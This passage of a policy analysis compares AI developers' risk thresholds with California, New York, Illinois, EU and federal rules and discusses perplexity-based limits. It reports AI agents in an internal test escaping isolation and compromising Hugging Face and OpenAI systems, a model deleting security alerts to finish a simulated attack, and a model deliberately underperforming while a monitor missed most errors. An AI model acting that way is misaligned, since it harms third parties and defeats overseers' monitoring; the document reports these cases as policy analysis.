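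A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that honestly misjudges a difficult test result. It may also protect a company that adopts a convenient reading of a vague threshold, if the reading is reasonable and the company believes it.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never published a transparency report would break the law without facing this fine. For a company with annual revenue of just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a company that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or many.

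SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. For this purpose, the definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models of any size, so an employee could report a danger from a model too small for the publication duties to apply.

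### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

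The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions and the phrase about human oversight. All three definitions therefore exclude the closely supervised attack on the payments company. Both acts also use California's compute and revenue thresholds. The main differences are in what developers must do.

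| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Disclosure statement | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
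| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |

New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California. A company there must report an incident within three days of having good reason to believe it occurred, even if it is still investigating. In California, the company could argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

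The disclosure statement identifies the developer, its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. A large developer can't lawfully develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement, and the state can fine it $1,000 for each day without one. This is the closest the three laws come to requiring permission to operate, but the statement contains nothing about what the model can do.

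New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including its thresholds. California's framework requirement doesn't include that phrase, so a vague framework may be harder to defend in New York.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

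Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

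The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, and describes any material deviations. It also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company's thresholds are set in the right place, so a developer with lax thresholds could get a better report than one with strict thresholds if it follows its procedures more carefully.

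Illinois will also let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own Act, if that law requires similar audits and incident reports. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reporting.

### The federal definition of 2023

The state laws use the same 10²⁶ threshold as Executive Order 14110, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. That order, which President Joe Biden issued in 2023, required developers to report to the government on models above the threshold.

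The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by what they could do, including automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. This criterion is close to the exploit condition in OpenAI's High threshold, and it applies whether or not a person supervises the resulting attack. A model that found flaws for a human hacker to use could therefore raise the concern the order described, while SB 53 would cover only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

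President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws use the order's compute threshold but not its description of cyber capability.

### Federal policy since then

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order under which developers can submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compared this option with the Biden-era requirement. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. Although the review is voluntary, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing time for it in their release schedules.

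The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Like the EU's term "high-impact capabilities", this description compares models with one another rather than specifying a fixed ability. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September, advocates asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, the public can't check how officials decide which models to review.

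The federal government can also restrict a model without the company's consent, even though no federal rule sets a public capability threshold for doing so. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

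- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the models don't hack systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

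The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They did not agree on a common auditor or method for testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord's four layers concern how a company checks its own controls, so two signatories could both follow them while using very different capability thresholds.

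A company that broke its promises under the accord would face no penalty for that alone. But if it falsely claimed to have completed the outside audit, it might violate California's SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, and SB 53 would give way to such a law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the proposal as not enacted.

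## Where do developers' thresholds and legal categories fail to match?

Developers' thresholds describe what a model can do, while EU and Californian law classify models mainly by training compute. A model can therefore be dangerous by its developer's standard but fall outside both laws, or trigger legal duties without having any dangerous ability. OpenAI's documents show the difference, because the company now has one framework for its own thresholds and another for regulators.

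### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, restates much of the company's Preparedness Framework in legal terms. It serves as the safety framework that SB 53 requires in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of a separate framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law.

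The governance framework has three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Tier 2 contains the whole High threshold but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that could run attacks only with a government's computing budget might therefore meet the High threshold without reaching Tier 2. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 also include technical novelty, stealth and consistency, which the High threshold doesn't. If these are requirements rather than illustrations, they also make Tier 2 harder to reach than High.

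Tier 1 covers everything below that, from help no better than public sources to "material technical assistance" with live attacks that use known methods. One of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. So a criminal who guides a model through a damaging campaign with familiar techniques may be getting only Tier 1 help.

The top two tiers in OpenAI's governance framework describe nearly the same abilities as High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework, but the governance framework covers much smaller harms. The Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident, a standard that roughly follows California's law.

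This is hard to justify, because a model presumably needs less skill to cause $1 billion in damage than to cause $200 billion. Model C, one of the four invented models used earlier to test OpenAI's definitions, can take over weakly defended networks that have old, known flaws. Criminals who used it against hundreds of companies at once could cause more than $1 billion in damage. But Model C might be only Tier 1, because its targets are easy and its methods are familiar. OpenAI could answer that it also weighs the scale and probability of harm, so it could refuse to release a Tier 1 model. But it designs its routine tests to show whether a model has reached a new tier, so it could easily miss a danger within Tier 1.

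OpenAI's version of California's figure is also slightly narrower, because SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including", so it could still assess the risk of an attack that mostly injured people, but it hasn't clearly committed to doing so.

The EU Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but it gives no numbers and uses vague terms such as "many" and "reasonably hardened". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows that a tier can be defined numerically. A model reaches one of its tiers when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe this definition. The definition would also have become outdated quickly, since GPT-5.5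 solved most of AISI's tasks of that length on every attempt.

### What the legal version adds and leaves out

The governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control because the EU Code requires developers to address both. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list in 2025, and it still has no tiers for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

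OpenAI has tiers for loss of control that combine skill, autonomy and the ability to deceive. A Tier 2 model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for evading monitors. In OpenAI's test of hidden underperformance, a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors, so Astra may be close to Tier 2. OpenAI warns that most of these tiers may change substantially.

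The most important omission at Tier 3 is OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model. At Tier 3, OpenAI commits only to withholding a model from deployment while the remaining risk is above a level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable.

The governance framework also covers fewer models than the Preparedness Framework. It applies only to models that California defines as frontier models or that the EU Act classifies as having systemic risk, while the Preparedness Framework applies regardless of training compute.

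Its coverage of internal use is limited too. OpenAI applies its risk assessments to models it has released, and "in some cases" to internal ones if the risk comes from circumventing oversight. These assessments would probably not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to attack a bank, unless the attack also involved evading OpenAI's controls. The Preparedness Framework covers significant internal agents and requires OpenAI's approach to Critical models to withstand malicious insiders as well as misaligned models.

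### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones before OpenAI did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025 and describes the company as the first major AI developer to publish such a plan. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and has tiers for assessing capabilities in these areas. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

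Anthropic therefore has cyber tiers in its legal document but no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy, although one would expect a voluntary policy to go further than the law. This is partly because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a footnote, leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate documents. A cyberattack that cost $1 billion could be catastrophic under California's law and still fall far short of Anthropic's own, much narrower definition.

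Google is also subject to both sets of rules, since it signed the EU Code and is large enough for SB 53's heavier duties. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, the same month California enacted SB 53. The framework's cyber level refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which can't be compared with California's figures until someone defines "severe".

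### Thresholds and legal categories side by side

The EU classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, so this category doesn't correspond to a capability threshold. The legal categories of systemic risk and catastrophic risk are more similar to capability thresholds, but they differ from OpenAI's levels in several ways.

| | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | EU systemic risk | California catastrophic risk |
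|---|---|---|---|
| What is classified | An ability of a model | A general-purpose model, then each risk it creates | A model by compute, and a risk by the cause and scale of harm |
| Trigger | Evidence that the model has the ability, or at High, failure to rule it out | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or capabilities that match the most advanced models | For the model, more than 10²⁶ operations; for the risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
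| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | The Act sets the presumption, the Commission decides disputes and the developer sets tiers | The law defines the model, the developer assesses the risk and the Attorney General can sue |
| Role of human direction | In cybersecurity, the model must do most or all of the work; in biology, advice can be enough | Not required either way, though autonomy can support a designation | A cyberattack counts if it lacks meaningful human oversight, or if the model evades control |
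| Consequence | Safeguards before release at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Published reports, and for large developers a framework they must follow |
| Who can change it | OpenAI | EU lawmakers, the Commission for the compute figure, and developers for their own tiers | The Legislature, and developers for their own frameworks |

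OpenAI avoids a gap in the definition in California's SB 53 by also following the EU's definition. SB 53 excludes attacks that a criminal closely supervises, unless the model evades control. OpenAI's category of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors, whether or not they supervise the model, so it covers the supervised attack on the payments company, even though the tiers might not reflect how dangerous the model was.

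### A High model below the compute thresholds

Birch, a hypothetical model, took 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the EU's compute threshold and about a tenth of California's. If its developer used another 10²³ FLOP to train it on hacking exercises until it could find and exploit useful flaws automatically, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below both thresholds.

By OpenAI's standard, Birch would now be High and would need safeguards before release. SB 53 would give California no power over it. The European Commission could designate it as having systemic risk only by showing that it was equivalent to the most advanced models, which by late 2026 can do much more than High requires. Birch could therefore be a serious danger to ordinary companies and still be too far behind Astra for the Commission to designate it.

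If OpenAI had built Birch, its Preparedness Framework would apply to the model, but the governance framework that California requires developers to publish and follow would not. That framework applies to a developer's frontier models (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and Birch isn't one. OpenAI's promise to protect Birch would therefore be voluntary.

This case will probably become more common as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Distillation makes it more likely in the EU, where the larger model's compute doesn't count.

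### A larger model that meets no threshold

Training Cedar, another invented model, took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its developer removed almost everything about hacking and biology from the training data. Cedar writes and translates very well. It can't exploit a software flaw, help with a laboratory problem or do AI research by itself, and it meets none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds.

Cedar is still a frontier model in California. A large developer would have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it released Cedar, and follow its published framework. The EU would presume that Cedar has systemic risk. The developer could argue that Cedar is much less capable than the leading models, but Cedar's excellent general abilities would weaken that argument.

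This burden seems reasonable. Nobody can be sure that removing data worked without testing the model, and the developer knows the training compute before it can run those tests. The EU Code also lets the developer place Cedar in its lowest tiers, so the developer needn't apply the safeguards it would use for Astra.

### Critical at one company, unclassified at another

OpenAI placed Astra at Critical because of its hacking ability. If Anthropic had built the same model, that ability wouldn't have met any of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could have counted only indirectly, towards the threshold for misaligned systems.

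The legal categories don't depend on who built the model, so they would be the same at both companies, but the consequences could differ. OpenAI's promise to halt development would apply to the model, whereas Anthropic would decide case by case, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic would also have to assess the model under its compliance framework, which does have cyber tiers.

The EU Code wouldn't necessarily remove this difference, since each developer sets its own tiers.

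### A dangerous model inside the company

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can do damage before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents responsible were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. They escaped isolation and compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the internal model "looks awfully like" it met the Critical criteria, and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed. Their argument is reasonable for the operation route, because the agents had only a test to complete and devised their own attack on a company that nobody had told them to target. It is less convincing for the exploit route. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking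 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials and one previously unknown vulnerability, which falls well short of exploits for "many" systems. OpenAI evidently disagreed with the critics, since it called Astra, which was not among the agents, the first model it had designated Critical.

California's SB 53 includes unreleased models in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the state receives confidential summaries of developers' assessments of internal use. But the law sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop using a model internally. In the EU, lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to incidents like this one.

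This gap is serious because developers know least about a new model during internal tests, when they often run it with fewer restrictions than they would for customers.

### When a voluntary promise gains legal force

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. If that framework ruled out releasing a Tier 3 model to anyone whose identity the developer hadn't checked, an open release would be a violation. Breaking the same promise would not violate this part of the law if the promise appeared only in a blog post or a voluntary policy.

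The document a company chooses as its legal framework therefore matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen their newer compliance documents over their older policies. OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical appears in its older Preparedness Framework but not in its newer governance framework. The governance framework had been public for more than two months when the question arose in August of whether OpenAI had really halted work on Astra. So even if OpenAI had not paused at all, California would probably have struggled to fine it for breaking its framework.

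A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and older laws against deceptive business practices also apply. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating a law against unfair or fraudulent practices.

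According to the Associated Press, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July.

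A developer can also change a binding promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently weaken a tier, release a model under the new wording the next day and tell the public four weeks later. OpenAI sets itself the same 30-day limit. Its legal department oversees changes to the governance framework, and the company presents material changes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

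Anthropic argued when it published its compliance framework that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". That is fair, but the law still allows companies to abandon them openly. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to hold back models until its safeguards were ready, though that promise was in its voluntary policy.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's requirement that developers disclose information directly to regulators. Illinois will add annual audits in 2028.

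### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that the release lacked the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. The group relied on that framework because OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework.

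The dispute is over how three passages fit together. In the column on safeguards for High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protections "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model could get past the company's isolation and monitoring, and begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In a later table, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category.

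OpenAI argued that the phrase about autonomy also limits the requirement for safeguards. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had already called the wording "ambiguous" and said that OpenAI meant to require these protections only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. The company concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

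The framework's text fits the Midas Project's interpretation better than OpenAI's. The later table requires a report at High whatever the model's autonomy, and one of the listed arguments that OpenAI may make in that report is that the model can't act autonomously. There would be little reason to list that argument if a lack of autonomy meant no report was needed. Calvin also rejected OpenAI's explanation and said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's interpretation does make practical sense, because a model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is much less likely to escape and cause lasting damage than one that can work for weeks.

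OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that level of hacking ability. But it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it admitted having no robust tests for it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards.

The test results were inconclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and finished the attack. US government testers saw it keep making progress over tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage operations, and in Irregular's other tests it sometimes asked for hints or gave up.

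OpenAI had some protection because it monitored the model's internal use and saw signs that the model rarely misbehaved. But the monitors checked actions only after the model had taken them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal use. If the framework did require the protections, this account suggests that OpenAI hadn't met the requirement.

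The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint doesn't appear to have led to a public ruling or fine. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the Preparedness Framework.

### Does the law encourage loose thresholds?

The complaint gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 requires a framework but sets no minimum for its thresholds, so a strict promise creates a legal risk that a competitor with a weaker framework avoids. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, similarly told Nolan that the law mostly lets companies choose a safety plan and change it as needed, provided they are honest about it.

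OpenAI's governance framework is at least consistent with this concern. It omits both the promise to halt at Critical and the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment. It also says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits the company to independent testing in some cases.

This doesn't show that OpenAI weakened its promises to avoid being sued. OpenAI designed the governance framework to meet minimum legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The governance framework also covers additional risks and a lower level of harm than the Preparedness Framework does. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for OpenAI, so it would be a weak reason to rewrite a safety policy, although a public accusation or a larger lawsuit might be a stronger one.

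Vague wording also does little to protect a developer. OpenAI faced the Midas Project's complaint partly because its framework could be read in two ways. The complaint would have been much weaker if the framework had said in 2025 that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. SB 53 therefore gives developers more reason to make narrow promises than vague ones. From January 2027, New York will require developers to describe their thresholds "in detail", but they can still set detailed thresholds that few models will ever reach.

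## Could developers and lawmakers share one set of thresholds?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed thresholds for the whole industry. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a common measure of ability and to stop at set points until their safeguards catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to give a public authority the power to stop developers. Neither company has yet described its thresholds precisely enough for a regulator to apply them.

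### Four possible triggers

A shared threshold needs a trigger, the fact about a model that makes the rules apply. Laws now in force mostly use training compute, while most developers use descriptions of what a model can do. Google DeepMind and Meta also rely partly on estimates of risk. OpenAI's new proposal would add perplexity, a general measure of ability based on how well a model predicts text.

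| Trigger | Known before training? | Tracks danger? | Hard to game? | Comparable across developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Loosely, and less well as training becomes more efficient | Fairly, though distillation can hide some of it | Yes, if everyone counts the same operations |
| Described capabilities | No | Well, for dangers that someone has thought of | Only if testers try hard to elicit the ability | Only with shared tests |
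| Estimated risk | No, only a forecast | Directly, if the estimate is right | No, because it depends on many assumptions | Poorly |
| Perplexity | Roughly, from smaller training runs | Indirectly | Partly | Only with the same test text and an adjustment for how models divide it |

Compute is a practical basis for thresholds because it gives early notice and outsiders can verify it, which are the two concerns in California's law. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If efficiency tripled in a year, an equally capable model would need 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would put it below California's threshold.

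Holden Karnofsky defended thresholds that describe capabilities, even vaguely, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compared early if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company can test, find faults in and improve. He thought this approach might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. According to Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so they expect case-by-case regulation to fail.

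Thresholds based on estimated risk are closest to how governments treat other dangerous technologies. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards. The main objection, from Karnofsky's 2024 essay, is that AI's key risks are still speculative and poorly understood, so developers can't assess them as rigorously as a nuclear plant operator can assess a plant's risks. A poor estimate is also easy to manipulate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

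No trigger does well on all four criteria, so a shared system would probably need several. Compute or perplexity could determine which models need close testing, described capabilities could determine the safeguards, and an estimate of the remaining risk could determine whether the developer may go ahead. The EU's rules already work roughly like this, except that developers set their own tiers.

### How perplexity works

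A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has N tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Suppose two models each predict the next three tokens in a line of code.

| | Model X | Model Y |
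|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first token | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability given to the second token | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability given to the third token | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 2.81 | 2.10 |

For model Y, the calculation is (0.105 + 0.511 + 1.609) ÷ 3 = 0.742. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is e raised to that power, or about 2.10. Model Y's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

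OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki on 22 November, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

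### Why Pachocki wants common limits

Pachocki argues that new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls, and that nobody can predict which ones. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before the model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks that something similar could happen in research on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) as soon as 2027, and that monitoring would probably improve too slowly to keep up.

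Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to the current method of reading a model's chain of thought. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also leaves open what the safety milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

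Developers can test only for dangerous capabilities that someone has thought of, such as hacking. A limit on perplexity could also stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for, but because that ability is unknown, nobody can show that the limit is in the right place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. thezvi also questions whether the lower score caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about these models was improving at the same time.

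### What the score misses

Perplexity doesn't measure gains from reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model write out a chain of thought makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and could do much more. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's score, they might have made nearly all of that progress without reaching the limit.

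Pachocki answers that pretraining creates the abilities that later training brings out, and that developers should use other measurements alongside perplexity. This is a reasonable defence of perplexity as an early warning. But for a model that improves mainly through reasoning, developers would have to rely almost entirely on those other measurements, and they would again be arguing about capability tests.

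Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln p over all tokens is 20 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 20 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0. If the other's splits it into 25, the result is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8, which looks much better because lower scores are better.

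Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total by the length of the original text, so both models would score about 0.29. Microsoft has also made a direct comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided the text the same way OpenAI did, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, similar to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text a special case.

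Using bits per byte would remove one way to game the score. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of its model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use. Under a shared limit, developers might want to raise perplexity instead, because a worse score would let them continue. They could also worsen the score by training on less text of the kind used in the test. Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on, and a future model trained on little code could likewise look weak while being very good at biology.

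*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even on the same text, perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident each one is.

The lowest possible score is above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, but no one knows what that floor is. If it were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error that a model could still avoid. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits would become increasingly permissive.

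Ajeya Cotra of METR still considers perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and she wants other companies to publish their scores. thezvi agrees and thinks the scores would show how fast each company is improving, even if outsiders can't compare them between companies. He suspects Anthropic may have to wait until at least 14 December to publish, because its stock market listing legally restricts its public statements until then.

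### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the essay into a company proposal, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed limits on how far AI surpasses people. These limits could change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each threshold.

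OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests. A log-perplexity of 0.7 ranks a model against other models, but there is no agreed way to convert that score into a measure of how far the model has surpassed people. OpenAI therefore hasn't supplied the measure that the first principle needs.

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. It gives no pass mark, and the choice of one would matter a great deal. A rule could, for example, require a monitor to catch 90% of the mistakes a model makes on purpose when told to hide its ability. Judging by OpenAI's test of hidden underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have passed and Astra, which OpenAI has already released, would have failed.

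OpenAI's main argument for common rules is that a company loses ground to its rivals if it alone is cautious. It says its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that it often has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow. A voluntary agreement would help only if companies could check one another's scores and safeguards. OpenAI has not said who would do the checking or what penalty a company would face for crossing a limit.

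### Anthropic's draft bill

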